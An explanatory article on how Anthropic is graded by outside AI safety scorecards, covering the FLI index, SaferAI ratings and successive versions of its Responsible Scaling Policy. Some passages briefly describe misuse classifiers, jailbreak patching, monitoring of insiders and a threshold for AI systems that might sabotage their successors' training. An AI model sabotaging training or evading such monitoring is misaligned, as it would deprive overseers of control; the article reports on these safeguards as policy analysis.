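# How Anthropic Scores on Independent AI Safety Scorecards

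## Who grades AI developers on safety, and what do they read?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, usually comes first when outside groups grade AI developers on safety, but its marks are low. It received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and about a third of the available points from another group, SaferAI.

A safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades several AI developers on safety by a stated method. The people who compile one read documents, most of which the companies write themselves, and have no right to inspect a company's servers or question its staff. The most important document is the safety framework.

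### Safety frameworks, thresholds and AI Safety Levels

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It was the first company to publish a safety framework, and eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. Lawmakers in California and elsewhere have since built on these frameworks, though each company still writes its own.

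The basic device is a conditional promise. The company names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, called a capability threshold. It tests new models for that ability and puts stronger safeguards in place once a model has it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

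Anthropic sorts its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ASL-3 matters most for reading the scorecards. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the protections against misuse that it was planning for this tier in October 2024. The first is access controls, which allow a vetted research group looser restrictions than the general public. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, score the user's request and the model's answer as the model writes it, so that Anthropic can stop a dangerous answer partway through. For slower monitoring, an inexpensive model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff also look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and patch them. Other measures guard against theft of a model's weights, the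 numbers that make up the trained system. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a hardware key, a stated reason and someone's approval.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used the levels only to describe safeguards it already runs. For more capable future models, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known kind of weapon. Anthropic plans to respond by keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. A model crosses the higher one if it can replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, from a pool of a few hundred, to make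 a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic then plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. Anthropic's plan for these systems is mostly to report on their abilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring.

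The remaining threshold, automated research and development, is the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automated research. "Dramatically" means double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough by itself, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double its pace. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans among other things to log all its critical AI development work and have AI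 search the logs for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows this in practice. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. It therefore released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On automated research, Anthropic rated the model well below its human staff.

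Ten weeks later, Anthropic reached a different conclusion on that last point. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declares the automated-research threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

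Anthropic writes the thresholds and does much of the testing, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. This reliance on the company's own judgement is a large part of the case for having outsiders assess its safety work.

They are marking a document that moves. Anthropic's changelog gives these effective dates:

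- Version 1.0: September 19, 2023
- Version 2.0: October 15, 2024
- Version 2.1: March 31, 2025
- Version 2.2: May 14, 2025
- Version 3.0: February 24, 2026
- Version 3.1: April 2, 2026
- Version 3.2: April 29, 2026
- Version 3.3: May 26, 2026
- Version 3.4: July 8, 2026

Each grade for the policy applies to only one of these versions. The evidence cutoff for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, for example, was June 3, when version 3.3 was in force. Version 3.4 came out five weeks later.

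### The graders and what they want

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in 2014. Its largest donor by far is the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. It also has ties to companies it grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

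The results show little sign of favouritism, though. xAI received a failing grade in July 2026. Four months after ranking Anthropic first, the institute and Tegmark publicly criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item that links to the institute's statement. The institute has campaigned on this before. In 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It wants the race slowed, and ranking a company first in its index doesn't mean it endorses that company.

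The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as governance, and surveys the companies to fill gaps in the public record. A panel of seven outside experts then grades each company in each domain. In July 2026 the panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. The panel is independent of the companies, but some members hold strong views about them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute publishes only the average grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a split panel.

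SaferAI, a French non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, wants AI companies to manage risk the way the aviation and nuclear power industries do, and it marks their written frameworks against that standard. Its staff have scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Under this method, a company loses marks for vague wording even if it behaves well.

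One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produces AI Lab Watch. He scores AI companies on what they are doing to avert catastrophic risk. He last updated the scorecard in September 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy as version 3.0.

| Scorecard | Object of the grade | Grader | Evidence | Scale | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety work of nine companies in six domains | Seven outside experts, convened by the Future of Life Institute | Public documents, benchmark results and a company survey | Letters, A to F | July 2026 |
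| SaferAI ratings | Written safety frameworks of twelve companies | SaferAI's staff | The text of the frameworks | Percentage of weighted criteria | 2025, for the twelve-company comparison |
| AI Lab Watch | What companies do to avert catastrophic risk | Zach Stein-Perlman | Mainly public information | Percentage | September 2025 |

### Policy, practice and disclosure

When reading the table's second column, it helps to distinguish a company's written policy (what it says it will do), its practice (what it does) and its disclosure (what it publishes about either). A company can have a good policy and ignore it, or behave well without having a written policy. It can also have a good policy or good practice and publish nothing about it.

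An episode from Anthropic's record shows how grades for policy, practice and disclosure can differ. The first version of its safety policy called for testing its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished the latest round three days late. Some tests had also left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Someone grading the policy's text would have given credit for the three-month rule, while someone grading practice would have taken off a little for the delay and more for the weak tests. Someone grading disclosure would have added marks, since outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic published them. The company judged the risk from the lapses minimal. In the next version, it relaxed the interval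 to six months, which brought policy and practice back into line.

The July 2026 index has similar cases at other companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well on paper, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract forbidding criticism of the company. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no framework, so SaferAI's method would have nothing to mark. The institute's panel still grades them, largely on the basis of the Chinese rules they operate under.

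Practice is the hardest of the three to grade because most evidence of it comes from what companies disclose about themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its employees' use of its own models, including a section on the limitations of that monitoring. The appendix gives far more detail than a policy document would, but it is still the company's own account. Some evidence comes from benchmark results, press investigations, and tests by outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR. Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance roughly once a year, but under the policy the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

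Of the three scorecards, only SaferAI's grades policy alone. Stein-Perlman tries to grade practice but mostly has to infer it from what companies publish. The AI Safety Index combines many kinds of evidence, so a single letter grade from its panel can reflect a framework, an incident and a well-written system card.

### How to read the letters

American schools and universities grade with letters, then convert the letters to numbers and average them to get a grade-point average, or GPA. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F, the failing grade, 0. A plus or minus usually shifts the value by about a third of a point, so a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7.

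The Future of Life Institute uses this scale. If three of the seven reviewers give a company a B in some domain and the other four give it a C, the average is about 2.43 and the company gets a C+. For a student, a C+ is a pass, since many American universities require an average of 2.0 to graduate, but it is a poor mark because the typical average at those universities is now above 3.

The institute's reviewers give letter grades against absolute standards, not on a curve, so a company does not get a higher grade because the others are weak. The reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so no formula converts the 37 indicators into a grade. SaferAI instead uses fixed criteria and fixed weights. Its percentages do not convert into letters, so a score of 33 per cent is not equivalent to the F it would earn in an American exam.

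## How has Anthropic scored in the AI Safety Index?

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. It received a C in December 2024 and a C+ in each edition since, with scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 out of 4.3. No company has received a grade above C+.

The July 2026 edition is the newest, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it on its home page on December 2, 2026. Both earlier winter editions came out in December, so another may appear soon.

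| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ each |
| Summer 2025 (July) | 7 | 34 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | OpenAI, C (2.10) |
| Winter 2025 (December) | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | OpenAI, C+ (2.31) |
| Summer 2026 (July) | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | OpenAI, C (2.28) |

The Future of Life Institute has changed its test every time, and the oldest grade is the hardest to compare with the rest. For the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven experts graded six companies. Anthropic got a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*. By July 2025, Anthropic had risen to a C+, OpenAI to a C and Google DeepMind to a C-. Stuart Russell, a reviewer in both editions, saw some progress, according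 to the institute's newsletter. Changes in the method could also explain some of the rise, because the institute had reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 34 and changed the panel.

Anthropic's score rose by only 0.02 points between July 2025 and July 2026, while its two closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gained 0.18 and 0.25. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.36 in the second half of 2025, then widened slightly to 0.38. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic best in every domain in winter 2025, but in July 2026 it ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment.

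### How the institute arrives at a grade

For the July 2026 edition the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military use. They are spread unevenly across the six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. Examples are tests for dangerous abilities, controlled trials of how far the model helps people do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. Promises to test do not count.
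- Current harms (9 indicators) covers results on four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarks on AI output, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. It also covers whether customers can strip out a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further.
- Safety frameworks (4 indicators) covers how well the published policy identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who answers for them.
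- Existential safety (4 indicators) covers the company's plan for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It also takes in the company's monitoring of the models it uses internally, its research on extreme risks and its support for outside researchers.
- Governance and accountability (4 indicators) covers the company's legal structure and, in the other three indicators, its treatment of whistleblowers.
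- Information sharing (10 indicators) covers openness about how models are meant to behave, about incidents and about extreme risks, as well as the company's stance on AI legislation. Half of the indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

The institute chose indicators for which it could find evidence and on which companies differ noticeably. This excludes some important practices. For example, the index doesn't measure how much a company invests in protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

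The institute also borrows from the other two scorecards. SaferAI supplied the indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence behind them, although the institute's own reviewers assign the scores. For technical research, the institute started from AI Lab Watch's list of companies' publications and added newer work and more companies. Because the index and SaferAI rely on largely the same evidence about Anthropic's written policy, any agreement between them on that policy counts for less than it would if each had gathered its own.

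To pick the companies, the institute consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on April 11, 2026. It wanted the developers of the most capable models, plus at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company continues to invest heavily. Mistral, a French company, was new to the index.

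The institute's staff then read system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with company leaders, and added benchmark results and press investigations. They used a company's own documents rather than second-hand reports where they could. Press reports were most useful for practices that companies had kept quiet about. The evidence cutoff can exclude a company's newest model. In winter 2025 the cutoff was November 8, so the grades did not account for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released before the report came out.

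The company survey, which the institute emailed on April 20, had 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Two questions now cover companies' financial and governance ties to the outside evaluators who test their models, so that reviewers can judge how independent those evaluators are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, the first time it has failed to respond. Answering helps a company because its answers become evidence and because one of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether it replied. Anthropic also completed the winter 2025 survey, which the institute listed among Anthropic's improvements that year.

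All this evidence goes into grading sheets, which take up about 85 pages of the July 2026 report. For each indicator, the sheets explain what the indicator covers and why it matters, then set out the facts for each company. The institute adds a short summary of Chinese regulation in each domain. Chinese developers tend to follow government rules and technical standards and publish few voluntary promises, which a reviewer used to American companies could mistake for neglect. Where relevant, the sheets refer to the EU code and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers may use these as background, but the institute does not treat them as grading criteria.

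The reviewers received the sheets on June 3. They can add a short justification to each domain grade, but nobody grades the individual indicators. Reviewers choose their own weights, so one might care most about benchmark results in current harms and another about military contracts. The institute assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain.

The institute then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Every domain therefore counts for a sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten. A reviewer has more influence in a domain that fewer people grade. Each reviewer's grade makes up one eighteenth of a company's overall score in a domain with three reviewers, and one forty-second in a domain with seven.

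### Why 2.66 is a C+

In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, a B− for current harms, a B− for safety frameworks, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and accountability, and a B+ for information sharing. Converting the letters to points and averaging them gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The Future of Life Institute published 2.66. The difference almost certainly comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores, but it appears to round each one down to the nearest letter grade for publication. A domain average of 2.95 would be printed as a B− (2.7), although it is much closer to a B.

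The institute does not spell out this rule, but all 24 overall grades since July 2025 fit it. Alibaba Cloud got a D− with an overall score of 0.87, which is closer to a D (1.0) than to a D− (0.7). xAI got an F with 0.65, just below a D−.

Z.ai's results show that the domain letters work this way too. Its six letters in July 2026 were F, C−, D−, F, F and D. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Z.ai's overall score could have been at most about 0.82. It scored 0.88, so at least some of its domain averages must have been well above the face value of their letters.

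Anthropic scored 0.04 below the 2.7 needed for a B−. Because the overall score is an average of six domains, it needed about 0.24 more points in total across them. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain. One reviewer changing a B to a B+ would raise that domain's average by 0.06, so four such changes would have been enough to make Anthropic the first company to score above a C+.

OpenAI fared worse under the same cutoff, as its score fell by only 0.03 between the last two editions, from 2.31 to 2.28, but this took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Future of Life Institute marks the change with a downward arrow, though its report gives OpenAI a C+ in the running text and a C in the table. The table is the better guide, because a C fits the rounding rule and matches the grade on the institute's online scorecard and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities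 grow* (2026).

The scores are much more useful than the letter grades for comparisons over time. OpenAI's letter grade fell and Anthropic's did not, although their scores fell by 0.03 and 0.01 respectively.

### Which domain grades really moved

Anthropic's overall score was almost the same in the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions, but four of its six domain grades went up and two went down. These editions are the best pair to compare because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers.

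Each letter grade covers a range of averages, so the same change in letter can reflect a small or a large change in the average. A domain that goes from 2.69 to 2.70 rises from a C+ to a B−, and so does one that goes from 2.30 to 2.99. The fourth column gives the limits that follow from the rounding rule. The last column shows how the letter grades changed for the seven other companies that appear in both editions.

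| Domain | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Change in Anthropic's average | Other seven companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | Down by 0.3 to 1.0 | 1 up, 1 same, 5 down |
| Current harms | C+ | B− | Up by less than 0.7 | 3 up, 2 same, 2 down |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− | Up by less than 0.7 | 2 up, 3 same, 2 down |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | Up by less than 0.7 | 1 up, 6 same |
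| Governance and accountability | B− | B | Up by less than 0.6 | 1 up, 1 same, 5 down |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ | Down by less than 0.7 | 2 up, 5 down |

Only the fall in risk assessment must have been substantial. The six indicators in that domain stayed the same, so new questions cannot explain it. Stricter reviewing probably explains at least part of it, and the lower grade does not show that Anthropic's testing got much worse. OpenAI also dropped from a B to a C+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud went from a D to an F. In winter 2025 the institute was already urging DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish system cards and basic evaluations, so their testing had little room to get worse. The reviewers may have had good reason to be stricter, since tests that were adequate for last year's model can be too weak for a more dangerous one.

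The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 in winter 2025 to 1.39 in July 2026, which also suggests that the panel may have become stricter. Only Meta improved its overall score. Anthropic's score fell by 0.01, compared with an average drop of 0.17. If the panel did become stricter, Anthropic's practices may have improved slightly while its score stayed flat. It is also possible that practices got worse across the industry but not at Anthropic. The published figures cannot separate the two explanations.

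Anthropic's grade for information sharing fell from an A− to a B+, probably for a similar reason. The ten indicators did not change, and most other companies' grades fell too. Anthropic's drop may have been anywhere from a few hundredths of a point to more than half a point.

The case for a real improvement is strongest in governance. Anthropic's score rose while those of five of the other seven companies fell. Anthropic had also promised in winter 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by the July 2026 edition only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one.

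Anthropic completely rewrote its policy between the two grades for safety frameworks. Version 2.2 was in force at the winter cutoff and version 3.3 at the summer cutoff. The panel gave the new policy a slightly higher grade even though Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, a change that made at least one reviewer furious. Because the panel weighs the whole document, added detail can outweigh a weaker commitment, and the grade alone does not show when this has happened.

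The rise in Anthropic's current harms score cannot be interpreted with confidence, because the institute added two indicators, serious incidents and military use, to the original seven. The military indicator is unlikely to have helped Anthropic, since the reviewers criticised its defence work. The incidents indicator may have helped, because several competitors face lawsuits over deaths and self-harm. Nobody outside the institute can work out what Anthropic would have scored on the original seven.

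In existential safety, Anthropic rose from a D to a D+, as did OpenAI. The indicators did not change here either, so the rise may reflect additional research and monitoring. The improvement may also be very small, and the reviewers still found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit safety strategy.

Turnover on the review panel could explain any of the smaller score changes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left after winter 2025, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. If five people grade governance and a reviewer who would have given Anthropic a C is replaced by one who gives it a B, the domain average rises by 0.2 without Anthropic doing anything, and that can be enough for a higher letter grade. The problem is worse over longer periods, since only four of the seven reviewers from December 2024 were on the panel in July 2026. The institute could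 settle the question by publishing a second set of averages from the reviewers who served in both editions, without revealing anyone's individual grades.

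## How has SaferAI rated Anthropic's written safety policy?

SaferAI's latest available mark for Anthropic is 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That was the highest score among twelve companies, one point ahead of OpenAI.

| Rating | Policy version | Anthropic's score | What SaferAI read |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.0 | 2.2 out of 5 | All public documents |
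| October 2024, revised | 2.0 | 1.9 out of 5 | All public documents |
| July 2025 | Probably 2.2 | 35% | The policy only |
| December 2025, revised March 2026 | 2.2 | 34% | The policy only |

The scores drift downwards, but SaferAI changed its method between the second and third rows of the table, so scores from before the change can't be compared with those from after it.

### How SaferAI marks a policy

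SaferAI now gives credit only for what a company commits to in its published framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once. They add that some companies publish far more than others, which would give them an advantage if everything counted. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. SaferAI gives no credit for this unless it also appears in Anthropic's policy, because it may have been a one-off experiment. The same rule applies to the ASL-3 classifiers and access controls that Anthropic describes on its page of policy updates.

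The 65 criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal for managing AI risk. They fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. It should review the known risks, search for unknown ones and model the steps by which each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, known as its risk tolerance, and how it turns that into measurable limits.
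- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the monitoring of both model and safeguards over time.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the company tells the public.

Much of the second dimension concerns pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, for instance by its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. In an ideal framework, the company promises that once the hacking score passes a set level, it will keep the jailbreak rate below a limit such as 1 per cent. It also explains why those two thresholds keep the risk within the company's tolerance. No company in the study came close to this for safeguards against misuse, where the highest mark for setting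 a numerical limit was 10 per cent.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A zero means that the company doesn't mention the subject, 50 means decent information with important gaps, and 100 means an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher marked the first three dimensions and another marked governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

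SaferAI rated twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 marks. For each mark, it publishes the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, over 100,000 words in all. Readers can therefore look up the reason for any mark, which they can't do with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

### An example: the Responsible Scaling Officer

One governance criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, two companies scored 25 per cent and the other nine scored zero.

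The evidence is Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and overseeing the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This covers both halves of the criterion, since Anthropic names an executive and makes securing resources part of the job.

SaferAI withheld the last quarter because it could not tell whether the officer belongs to the "first line", which makes decisions in conventional risk management, or the "second line", which advises and challenges the decision-makers. An officer who approves the release of a model looks like part of the first line, which would leave the second line empty.

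SaferAI bases this doubt on the policy's text, but the choice of people for the job also gives some reason for it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both had senior roles in building the models they were supposed to hold back if necessary.

This mark has little effect on the total. The weights appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from the July 2025 index that uses SaferAI's criteria. The risk officer counts for 17 per cent of a group called "advisory and challenge", which counts for 20 per cent of governance, which counts for 25 per cent of the total:

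0.17 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0085

The criterion is therefore worth 0.85 points out of 100, of which Anthropic earned about 0.64. Resolving the ambiguity completely would raise its overall score by only about a fifth of a point, so a company cannot raise its rating much by fixing a few details.

### Why Anthropic's score fell in October 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Elon Musk's xAI came out worst. SaferAI scored companies from 0 to 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong risk management. No company came near 4, and Anthropic received 2.2.

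These ratings had only three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI left out governance because good governance tends to improve the other dimensions, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. SaferAI read all the companies' public documents, including system cards and research papers.

The companies did worst on risk tolerance, which SaferAI considers the most important part. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post about the ratings, illustrates the problem with an argument its staff say they have often encountered. One person thinks ASL-3 safeguards are too weak for an ASL-3 model because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. Another puts the chance of that at about 5 per cent and finds it acceptable, since doing nothing also carries risks. A 5 per cent chance of a million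 deaths is 50,000 expected deaths. The two disagree about whether that is tolerable, and no test of the model can settle that.

SaferAI argues that every company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a risk tolerance, even if it hasn't written it down. It wants that tolerance published as a number so that outsiders can object to it. It cites the precedent of nuclear power, where early estimates of accident risk were poor but improved once experts had to publish and defend their methods. SaferAI concedes that AI has little of the public data or risk modelling that such estimates need, and it began its own work on them with a single risk, AI-enabled cyberattacks. The argument is strongest as a case for disclosing the reasoning behind a threshold, because a precise probability of catastrophe would be hard to defend at present.

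On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy with version 2.0, and SaferAI lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 2.0 made several commitments less specific.

Version 1.0 of the policy tied some consequences to test results. A model triggered the threshold for autonomous abilities if it passed at least 50 per cent of a set of tasks. In version 2.0, Anthropic described the dangerous abilities in words and would judge for itself whether a model had them. Staff would write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the staff had shown this.

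Anthropic also changed when ASL-3 protections were required. Under version 1.0, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own were enough. Version 2.0 made these signs a "checkpoint", which triggered more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but did not require the safeguards themselves.

The procedure for handling mistakes became looser too. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it had to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Version 2.0 allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3, with no deadline for replacing them with the actual ASL-3 measures.

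SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions of thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, so outsiders could no longer check whether the company had met its commitments and would have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic defended the new flexibility as the result of a year's experience and said its core promise, to train and deploy models only with adequate safeguards, had not changed. Other defenders pointed out online that version 1.0 had been less strict than it looked, because it had not fully specified any test or required Anthropic to design the tests before training a model. They also disputed the complaint that the chief executive could now simply declare a model safe, since staff first had to make the case in writing, which the two executives could then veto.

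One of the harshest critics withdrew parts of her complaint after hearing this, but still said the promise had become weaker. Someone could check the old condition, "at least 50 per cent of the tasks", while the new one depended on a judgement inside the company. One defender agreed that the interim measures were slightly worse than the old rule.

Anthropic's own compliance review supports the defenders in one respect. The numbers in the old policy were not holding up well after a year, and Anthropic had already replaced some of the placeholder tests in version 1.0 with others it considered more accurate. But a company can replace outdated numbers with better ones, and Anthropic mostly replaced its numbers with descriptions. SaferAI's method required a lower score for that, and a loss of 0.3 on a five-point scale seems moderate.

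### The 35 per cent of July 2025

By July 2025 SaferAI had rebuilt its method to rate only companies' safety frameworks, include governance, and give scores as percentages. Anthropic received 35 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 22, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 18. The Future of Life Institute described the practices of all twelve companies as weak to very weak.

Press coverage noted that Anthropic had scored higher in October 2024. Its score then was 1.9 out of 5, or 38 per cent on a simple conversion, compared with 35 per cent in the later rating. The three-point difference doesn't show whether the policy had become worse, because the later rating covered different documents and an extra dimension, although Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the two as the same analysis.

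The Future of Life Institute's score sheets from the same month give Anthropic's marks in three of the four dimensions: 28 per cent for risk identification, 26 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, and 48 per cent for governance. The score sheets also show how heavily SaferAI's method penalises a company that doesn't quantify acceptable risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives Anthropic 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. Three criteria for defining the tolerance make up 80 per cent of that mark. Anthropic received 25 per cent for defining one in words and nothing for defining one partly in numbers or fully in numbers, an average of about 8 per cent across the three. The other 20 per cent of the mark is for the process by which a company sets its tolerance, where Anthropic also received nothing. Setting a risk tolerance is worth 8.75 points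 of the overall score, and Anthropic earned about 0.6 of them.

xAI, which came below Anthropic overall, received 57 per cent for the same group of criteria. It had stated a level of harm in deaths and dollars in its draft framework. That is a real merit in a policy, though it shows how far a company can get on this part of the test by writing down a figure.

The other large gap was in the search for unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives Anthropic and every other listed company zero for this, except OpenAI, which received 3 per cent. Anthropic had a process for the dangers it had already named but had not committed in writing to look for others.

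### The study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI published its full study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The revised edition still assesses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, because version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | OpenAI |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | OpenAI |
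| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | Anthropic |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | Anthropic |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | Anthropic |

Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions, Anthropic averages about 29 per cent and OpenAI about 33. Those three dimensions are roughly what SaferAI covered in 2024, before it added governance. Whether Anthropic has the best written policy therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives to internal decision-making rules.

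Anthropic's highest mark among the governance scores that Stelling and colleagues discuss is 90 per cent, for protecting staff who speak up. Under the policy, employees can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. No other company made that promise in its framework.

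SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 per cent for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports. Anthropic received the same mark for commissioning outside reviews of its compliance about once a year. SaferAI did not give full marks for the reviews because they check only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, received 90 per cent on this criterion for combining annual external audits with outside advice on its assessments.

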